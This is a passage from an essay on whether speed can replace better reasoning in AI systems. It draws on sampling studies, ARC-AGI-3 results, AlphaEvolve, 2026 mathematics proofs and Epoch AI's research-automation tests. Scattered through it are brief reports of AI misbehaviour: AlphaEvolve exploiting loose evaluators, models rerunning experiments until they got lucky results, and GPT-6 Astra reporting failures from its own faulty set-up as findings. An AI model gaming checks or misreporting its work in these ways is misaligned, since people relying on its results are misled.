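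Coverage *c* often followed the curve *c* ≈ exp(*a* *k*^*b*), where *a* and *b* are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. For example, with *a* = −3 and *b* = −0.3, coverage is 5 per cent for one attempt, 22 per cent for ten, 47 per cent for a hundred and 69 per cent for a thousand. Coverage can keep rising for a long time, but each gain takes many times more attempts than the last.

Models of the same family had similarly shaped curves and differed mainly in how many attempts they needed to solve the same number of problems. If a larger model solved as many problems in one attempt as a smaller one did in fifty, it would also solve about as many in ten as the smaller one did in five hundred. This supports the view that a better mind is only a faster one, since a fixed multiple of attempts made up for the smaller model's weakness. More attempts did not make up for weakness in the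 Pythia results, where there was no measurable success to multiply.

More attempts also let a weaker model beat stronger ones on practical work. SWE-bench Lite is a set of real faults in published software, with automatic tests that check each repair. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent of them on its first attempt and 56 per cent within 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 per cent. Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also be cheaper. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 per cent for about $11 in total, while one attempt per fault with GPT-4o fixed 24 per cent for $39.

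Without an automatic verifier, most of the benefit disappeared. The researchers tried choosing the most common answer, and they tried using a reward model, a second AI trained to score answers. On a set of mathematics problems, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems it answered correctly at least once, from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. But the share for which the best selection method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Voting fails when the right answer is rare because more common wrong answers outvote it, however many times the model tries.

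Even the automatic tests were unreliable. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3 per cent of the problems had tests that could pass and fail the same repair on different runs. Of 122 programming problems with known correct solutions, 35 had tests that rejected at least one correct solution. A fast system that relies on such tests will sometimes discard a good solution or keep a bad one that passed by chance.

### New abilities or greater reliability

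In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. The method greatly improved AI systems' results in mathematics and programming. It may have taught them new ways to reason, or made them more often use reasoning they were already capable of.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they came from. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

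For example, suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model much better at one but unable to solve the other.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt, problem A | 5% | 60% |
| Chance per attempt, problem B | 1% | 0 |
| Average success with one attempt | 3% | 30% |
| Average success with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is ten times better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model would nearly always solve within 256 attempts.

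Yue and colleagues also found that the base models would have produced the trained models' reasoning with reasonable probability. They concluded that training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked answers, did add new patterns of reasoning. To check for lucky guesses, they read the answers to the hardest mathematics problems and found at least one properly reasoned solution for most of the problems the base models solved.

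Later work disputes the conclusion. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and others at the chip company NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that it could solve some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. Xumeng Wen and others argued the same year that lucky guesses had inflated the base models' scores. When they gave credit only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, the trained model still outperformed its base on hard competition problems, even with many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

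A curriculum could help because a model learns nothing from a problem until one of its attempts succeeds. If its chance of solving a hard problem is one in a million, a few dozen attempts will almost certainly all fail, and training will have no success to reinforce. But practice on an easier problem might raise its chance of solving a harder problem to one in fifty, and practice on that problem might do the same for the next. By the end, the model would reliably solve problems that it could not realistically have solved at the start.

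The two sides may agree more than they seem to. A base model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 0.3 per cent, so experiments of this size cannot show that a trained model's ability is wholly new. Conversely, Yue and colleagues admit that even random typing would find a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. An ability that appears once in a billion attempts is useful only to someone who can make about that many attempts and verify the results.

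When a good verifier is available, a model can make up for low reliability with speed. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a one in two chance of succeeding at least once in 693 attempts, so running it 693 times faster helps about as much as raising its success rate to one in two. Without a good verifier, speed can't replace reliability, because the model has no way to choose among its hundreds of answers. Faster hardware also lets a model practise more, so reinforcement learning can turn speed into lasting improvement, as self-play can for a game program.

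### Agents against experts

Repeated attempts at short problems are weak evidence about long projects, in which people learn as they go. METR compared repeated attempts with longer work in its 2024 benchmark RE-Bench, which gave AI agents and human experts seven open-ended tasks in AI research, such as making a program run faster on a graphics processor. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and the agents worked in the same environments.

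The agents generated and tested solutions more than ten times faster than the experts. With two hours in total for each task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent, even though the agents could test as many solutions in that time as the experts could in 320 hours. METR thought the agents often failed to respond to new information or build on their own progress.

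We would expect this pattern if speed helps more early and adaptability helps more later, but RE-Bench did not isolate those two factors. The agents differed from the experts in knowledge as well as speed. The 32-hour results also used the best of several attempts, and the human attempts came from different people, who brought a variety of ideas that repeated runs of one model may lack.

The models were also from 2024, so the eight-hour crossover is out of date. METR's 2025 study of time horizons, which included RE-Bench's tasks, estimated that the best model of early 2025 could complete about half of the tasks that took skilled people around an hour. The length of task that models could complete half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Whatever kept agents from making use of longer tasks was therefore not fixed. Time horizons can't show how much of the improvement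 came from speed, though, because they measure a task by how long it takes a person. Newer research benchmarks such as *ARE-bench* (2026) replace set tasks with researchers' real sessions and workspaces, where an agent must work within a project that someone else started.

### A test that counts actions

ARC-AGI-3 does not include speed in its score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched it in March 2026 to test how well AI systems learn in unfamiliar surroundings. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

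The scoring, as the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains it, depends on how many actions the player uses. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to complete a level and an AI needs *a*, the AI's score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

with a small allowance for beating the human figure. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they carry weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an AI that equals people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent.

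The game waits for the player's next action, and the score counts only actions that affect the game, so a model could think a million times faster without changing its score. The designers also guarded against blind guessing by rejecting levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. By the formula for repeated attempts, 10,000 random tries at a level right on that limit would succeed at least once 63 per cent of the time, but they would use so many actions that the score would be practically zero.

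An earlier preview of the test favored speed more. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), it ranked entrants by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. A program could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, so one that explored quickly and systematically could still do well even if it wasted many of them.

At least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it without help. At launch, the leading AI models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. Eight months later, the best had reached the top of the scale.

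| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up and slightly lower in the last column. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported the standard set-up scores for November that month. The scores in the last column come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its page on GPT-6 Astra. *Results* does not name the set-up used for Fable 5.2, but the score listed is far above the model's score on the standard set-up.

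### More thought or a better memory

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the adapted one it also keeps its earlier reasoning and a condensed record of a long game. This difference became controversial in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported much better results for GPT-5.6 Sol after the company let it keep its reasoning. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels on OpenAI's set-up, whereas no leading model had got past the first level on the official one. ARC Prize replied that fair comparison required a standard set-up, The Decoder reports.

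ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then tested one model on both set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before answering. This is about as close as anyone has come to giving the same mind more time and, separately, a better memory.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
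| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard set-up, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum more than tripled its score, though it did better with no reasoning than with a little. The increase also cut the cost of the test from about $38,000 to $26,000, probably because the model wasted fewer actions. This supports the case for speed, since a faster model could do the extra thinking without taking longer.

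Memory helped even more. The model scored 96.7 per cent with the fuller memory and no extra reasoning, compared with 62.7 per cent with maximum reasoning and only its notes. Among the games that the model solved both ways, the adapted runs also took less than a third of the time and used about half as much text. Faster hardware would have produced the standard score of 62.7 per cent sooner without raising it.

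The scores in the right-hand column are so close to the maximum that they leave little room for improvement, so they do not show that reasoning is useless to a model with a good memory. A harder test might separate the scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains from more reasoning time typically level off, which could happen because further reasoning no longer helps the model or because its score is already near the test's maximum.

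With maximum effort and the fuller memory, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, so it needed fewer observations than people to work out what to do. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and AI. It found that the best models tend to be inefficient only until they grasp how a game works, and then play about as efficiently as people. At least in small worlds with fixed rules and a definite goal, these models show the kind of adaptability that sceptics about speed say a fast mind might lack.

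A high score could also come from practice on similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 launch report warned that developers could train models on thousands of computer-generated imitations, and said something similar had probably happened with the two earlier ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3 had used those tests' code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code or the test's name. To reduce the risk, the designers kept most of the new games secret and made them unlike the public ones. ARC Prize does not describe GPT-6 Astra as having general intelligence, and says real problems are more open-ended than its games.

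### Changing a hypothesis

In spring 2026, models could often form a theory about a game but failed to correct it. ARC Prize staff read the reasoning behind 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models sometimes dropped correct ideas, kept wrong ones, or understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game. *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, published by The Decoder, describes a case in which Opus 4.7 completed a level by chance and took this as proof of its mistaken theory. A faster model that made the same mistake would have carried the theory into the next level sooner.

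By autumn, the most successful systems were checking their theories more carefully. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write its own programs, the model built a simulation of a maze game with moving guards and wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on screen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions. They write down which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out, so they don't have to test the same wrong idea twice. The system scored 75.6 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, although the underlying model did not change during a game and all the system's learning was in its notes and its record of the game.

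These are complete design cycles, but they don't isolate the effect of revision, because the autumn systems also had better models, memories and tools than the spring ones. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats ARC-AGI-3 as a useful test of whether an agent revises its ideas in response to evidence, but not as a definition of good reasoning. An agent that happens to guess the right rule first can score well without revising its ideas.

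Better-controlled experiments provide direct evidence to the contrary. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) gave models facts that supported an answer, which they all got right, then withdrew some of the support and asked again. The table shows how often their second answers were right on one set of questions, both when they answered immediately and when they wrote out their reasoning first.

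| Model | Immediate answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.6% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.9% | 99.2% |

The smallest Qwen model, when it reasoned before answering, did almost as well as one eight times larger that answered immediately. If the smaller model also ran fast enough, a person waiting for the answer could not easily tell the two apart. But OLMo-2-7B still got more than four in ten questions wrong after reasoning. Extra reasoning was much more helpful to a model that could already revise than to one that could not. The questions also contained all the information a model needed to find the right answer.

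Scientific evidence is usually less conclusive, so a model must also judge how much to revise its assessment. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models invented results that supported or counted against a hypothesis, for example that a drug makes a gene more active. On average, every model revised its assessment in the right direction, and most barely changed it when the result was inconclusive. But the size of the revision differed greatly between models given the same evidence in the same order.

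The size of a model's update matters most when experiments are slow. The researchers measured belief in decibans, a scale on which ten points multiply the odds by ten. Suppose a result justifies an update of ten points. A model that updates by ten will move from even odds to 91 per cent confidence after one experiment. A model that updates by only three will need four such experiments to become as confident. If each experiment takes a month, the second model will be three months behind, however quickly it thinks. A model that updates too much may abandon a good hypothesis after one misleading result and spend months testing a worse one.

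## AI systems in use: fast work and new solutions

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in May 2025, works on problems where a test takes minutes or hours instead of months. It runs complete design cycles, and nobody steps in between one attempt and the next. Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies an evaluator, a second program that runs any candidate and gives it a score.
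2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with a few others and their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the program. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, stronger one supplies occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program, starting with easy tests so that bad candidates fail early.
5. The database stores the program with its score. It keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't fill up with near copies.

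The language model does not change during the search. AlphaEvolve stores everything it learns about a problem in the database, so a copy with an empty database would have to start again.

Multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49 when applied twice, and the AI system AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48, even for grids of complex numbers. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent.

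Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve without letting it build on earlier results, by giving the language model the same starting program every time. It did worse on both kinds of problem they tried. It also did worse when they replaced the stronger language model with a small one. Building on earlier results and starting from better proposals therefore both helped in ways that extra attempts did not easily replace. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of proposals from a language model, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. The difference matters more when tests are slow. At one test a day, a million tests take 2,700 years and a thousand take less than three.

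Later systems have reduced the number of tests further. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) rejects proposals too similar to earlier ones without testing them, and it found a record packing of 26 circles in a square after about 150 candidates. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, often by having it write programs that searched for solutions. One slow call to the language model could then start a long search that used little compute. AlphaEvolve exploited any weakness in an evaluator, such as a small numerical tolerance, so they had to write the evaluators very carefully.

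### The mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about one in eleven. It fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

The best-known of these results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on the centre line of a certain strip. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge of the strip. OpenAI's model then excluded them from the outer eighth on each side. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying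 the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports.

djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best year brought four.

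Some of the proofs also used approaches that people had not. In 1970 mathematicians proved that no procedure can decide whether any given equation has whole-number solutions. The same problem for fractions stayed open because the expected proof needed a certain kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model's proof doesn't need such a formula. Other solutions applied known ideas in new settings. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the "deeply creative solutions" of two very different problems. Only ten of the proofs come with a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders can't tell how many approaches it abandoned.

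Most of the results took about three hours of computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 750,000 to 15 million words. A person thinking aloud at 150 words a minute, forty hours a week, would need between two weeks and ten months to say that many words.

Ten months is not long for a problem that specialists have known about for decades. If the model were only a faster version of a typical mathematician, ten extra months of thought should rarely have been enough. The model probably also had more knowledge available than any one mathematician, or was better at selecting approaches. The estimate is crude because people do much of their thinking without words, and because some of the problems may never have had ten months of anyone's full attention. The first result on the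 zeta function also came from a different procedure, which probably used far more than three hours of computing.

### How much cheap checking explains

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. The check is fast and its result is almost certain, and if a proof fails, Lean identifies the line with the error. Like the clicking dials on Simon's safe, this feedback shows the prover where to look next. The prover still needs a plan, because the check doesn't show whether a valid step leads anywhere useful.

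Writing proofs in Lean used to take people far longer than writing them in ordinary mathematics, but AI can now do much of the translation. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that this ability was changing mathematics. On the website Left to Solve, anyone can have an AI agent try one of 57,410 open problems, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the answer. Someone must still check that the Lean version of a problem matches the original. This is easy for the October result on the zeta function, because its statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

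When results are cheap to check, failures are also more affordable. OpenAI had announced ten earlier results that summer. It put the total cost of finding them at roughly $2,000, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve. The October figures allow an estimate that includes failures. Leech and colleagues put the cost per result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a result, OpenAI paid about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress.

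The models mostly produced general proofs, which are much harder to reach by trial and error than counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object that disproves a general claim, and a computer can often search for one with little insight. If the success came mainly from trying things quickly and checking them, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of the results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In the October release the share was 21 per cent.

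Lean also can't be the whole explanation, because mathematicians have had it since 2013 without producing a comparable wave of proofs. Only 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal in research mathematics. Easy checking probably mattered at least as much in the reinforcement learning that trained the models.

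Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University as saying that a colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. The difficulty may lie in the writing rather than in ideas beyond human reach, since Sauer could recognise his own method. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the October results, but expected mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas once they understood them.

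### Slower and less certain tests

A similar success rate takes more work in a laboratory than in mathematics. In November, OpenAI reported that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). That is about one in nine, slightly better than the mathematical rate of one in eleven, but somebody had to make and test all 322 proteins. Attaching to a target is also only the first test for a possible drug, and the later ones include years of human trials.

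If AI produces designs and hypotheses faster but laboratories test them no faster than before, untested ideas will pile up.

Even within one field, some kinds of new work are easier to check than others. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI system on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. In 496 cases, the system made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy, which a computer can confirm by running both versions. It also produced extensions to 923 of the articles. Economists have to judge whether each extension is worth publishing, which takes longer.

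*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of a whole cycle of AI research, in which each experiment was slow and its result uncertain. The group gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on graphics processors to invent a better way of training language models. It compared their results with a human invention from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods, and Fable 5 made none. At equal training time, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

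Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until they got lucky results. If random variation gives a test score a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than average. A faster researcher with this habit would only produce more convincing false discoveries. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match it, so finding a good idea was not the only difficulty; carrying out a known one was also hard.

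Epoch AI also gave models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 65 per cent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system that must decide what to revise.

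*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of a missed revision from an October version of the study. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, but set their word limits so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models. A person would probably have suspected the set-up, fixed it and run the pilot again. Astra had the opportunity to do the same, and more speed would not have led it to check the set-up.

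Models may still be able to revise their approach despite these failures. In two cases Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, and the best models have learned to play unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games with fewer actions than people. But these games give feedback after every action, which research often does not, and a flawed experiment may produce a tidy table of results with no sign of the flaw. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) finds that computing power is not the bottleneck for AI research agents, and that an AI reviewer's judgement of their papers cannot be trusted on its own.

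### AI in its makers' research

If fast work by itself led to better minds, AI laboratories should be the first to benefit. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a faster version of one piece of Gemini's code, which cut the model's training time by 1 per cent. This is a much smaller gain than in the speed explosion that Chalmers discusses, where each generation doubles the speed.

AI's total contribution to a laboratory's progress is harder to measure. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, as in the models that Ord examines, even a steady rate of progress could depend on help from AI. Google DeepMind would have to know how fast Gemini would have improved without that help, and a laboratory competing with rivals is unlikely to work without AI to find out.

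### Learning that lasts

Continual learning is learning that continues after a system's training has ended, as when an employee does better work on Friday because of a mistake made on Monday. It is difficult for neural networks because training them on something new tends to damage what they learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Systems in use in 2026 mostly rely on substitutes for continual learning. A model can learn within one session from the text in front of it, and can write notes for a later session. Its makers can also train a new version, as Epoch AI's experiment on training methods illustrates. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did not know about the human invention, but their successors apparently learned of it from more recent training data. Sol's own 3,000 hours of experiments would have reached its successor only if OpenAI had put them into the training data.

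Researchers have built models that change themselves. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write its own study material from it and train on that material. The model then answered 47 per cent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, up from 33 per cent. But after a series of such updates it did worse on the earlier passages, so it could not yet accumulate knowledge as a person does over a career.

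Some researchers think that a system without continual learning cannot count as generally intelligent, however well it performs. *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-5 at 57 per cent overall and zero for storing long-term memories. In a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel compared working with a system that cannot keep learning to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays one note, leaves, and is replaced by another who has read about the mistakes so far. He argued that no written instructions would let the next student play well at the first attempt. In an interview with Patel that November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a superintelligence as a mind that could learn to do every job, rather than one that already knew how.

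A model with fixed knowledge doesn't meet Sutskever's description of superintelligence, however fast it runs. The 2026 proofs are the best evidence against applying that description so strictly. The model often took only a few hours to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for decades, and whatever it learned on the way could fit in one session. Lasting learning matters more when the useful knowledge builds up slowly and nobody writes it down. Hong and colleagues found that models were worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined tasks such as coding. Fable 5.1, for instance, saw many of Epoch's charts and still produced a cluttered one. A new designer might do the same in her first week, but she would learn from her colleagues' corrections.

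AI systems also share knowledge in a way that people can't: once a company has trained a new version, every copy has the new knowledge. Stewart reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Epoch AI estimated up to nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist. If the company could learn from all of their work, one update might contain more experience than any person could gain in a lifetime, even though no agent learned anything lasting from its own work.

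### Speed, knowledge, copies and method

Deployed AI systems differ from people in at least four ways. They work faster, have read far more, can run as many copies at the same time, and use different methods. When one of them solves an old problem, observers can't tell how much each difference contributed.

New models often change several of these at once. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at about 75. Astra may have been faster because it made fewer mistakes. Speed alone also can't explain why models have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall index but trailed it on software engineering.

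Breadth of knowledge is easy to mistake for creativity. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on a public list between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because somebody found or verified the old solution. A system that has read almost everything will find many such solutions. Its breadth can also help with new proofs, since a proof can depend on combining results that no single person had read.

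A few comparisons isolate one difference. The trial that ran AlphaEvolve without its earlier results changed only the method. In Epoch AI's research test, the first two models had never seen the human invention, so they could not recall it, and they did badly. For speed, one commercial product now comes close to an accelerated mind. Customers can run Claude Fable 5.2 two and a half times faster for twice the price, as Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A researcher could give the fast and normal versions the same open problems, once with equal time and once with an equal number of words, to measure what speed alone adds.

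A factor of 2.5 is very small compared with a million, and the result would apply only to that model. It would also leave out the people involved. Alpöge, a number theorist, worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof does not show what either could have done alone.
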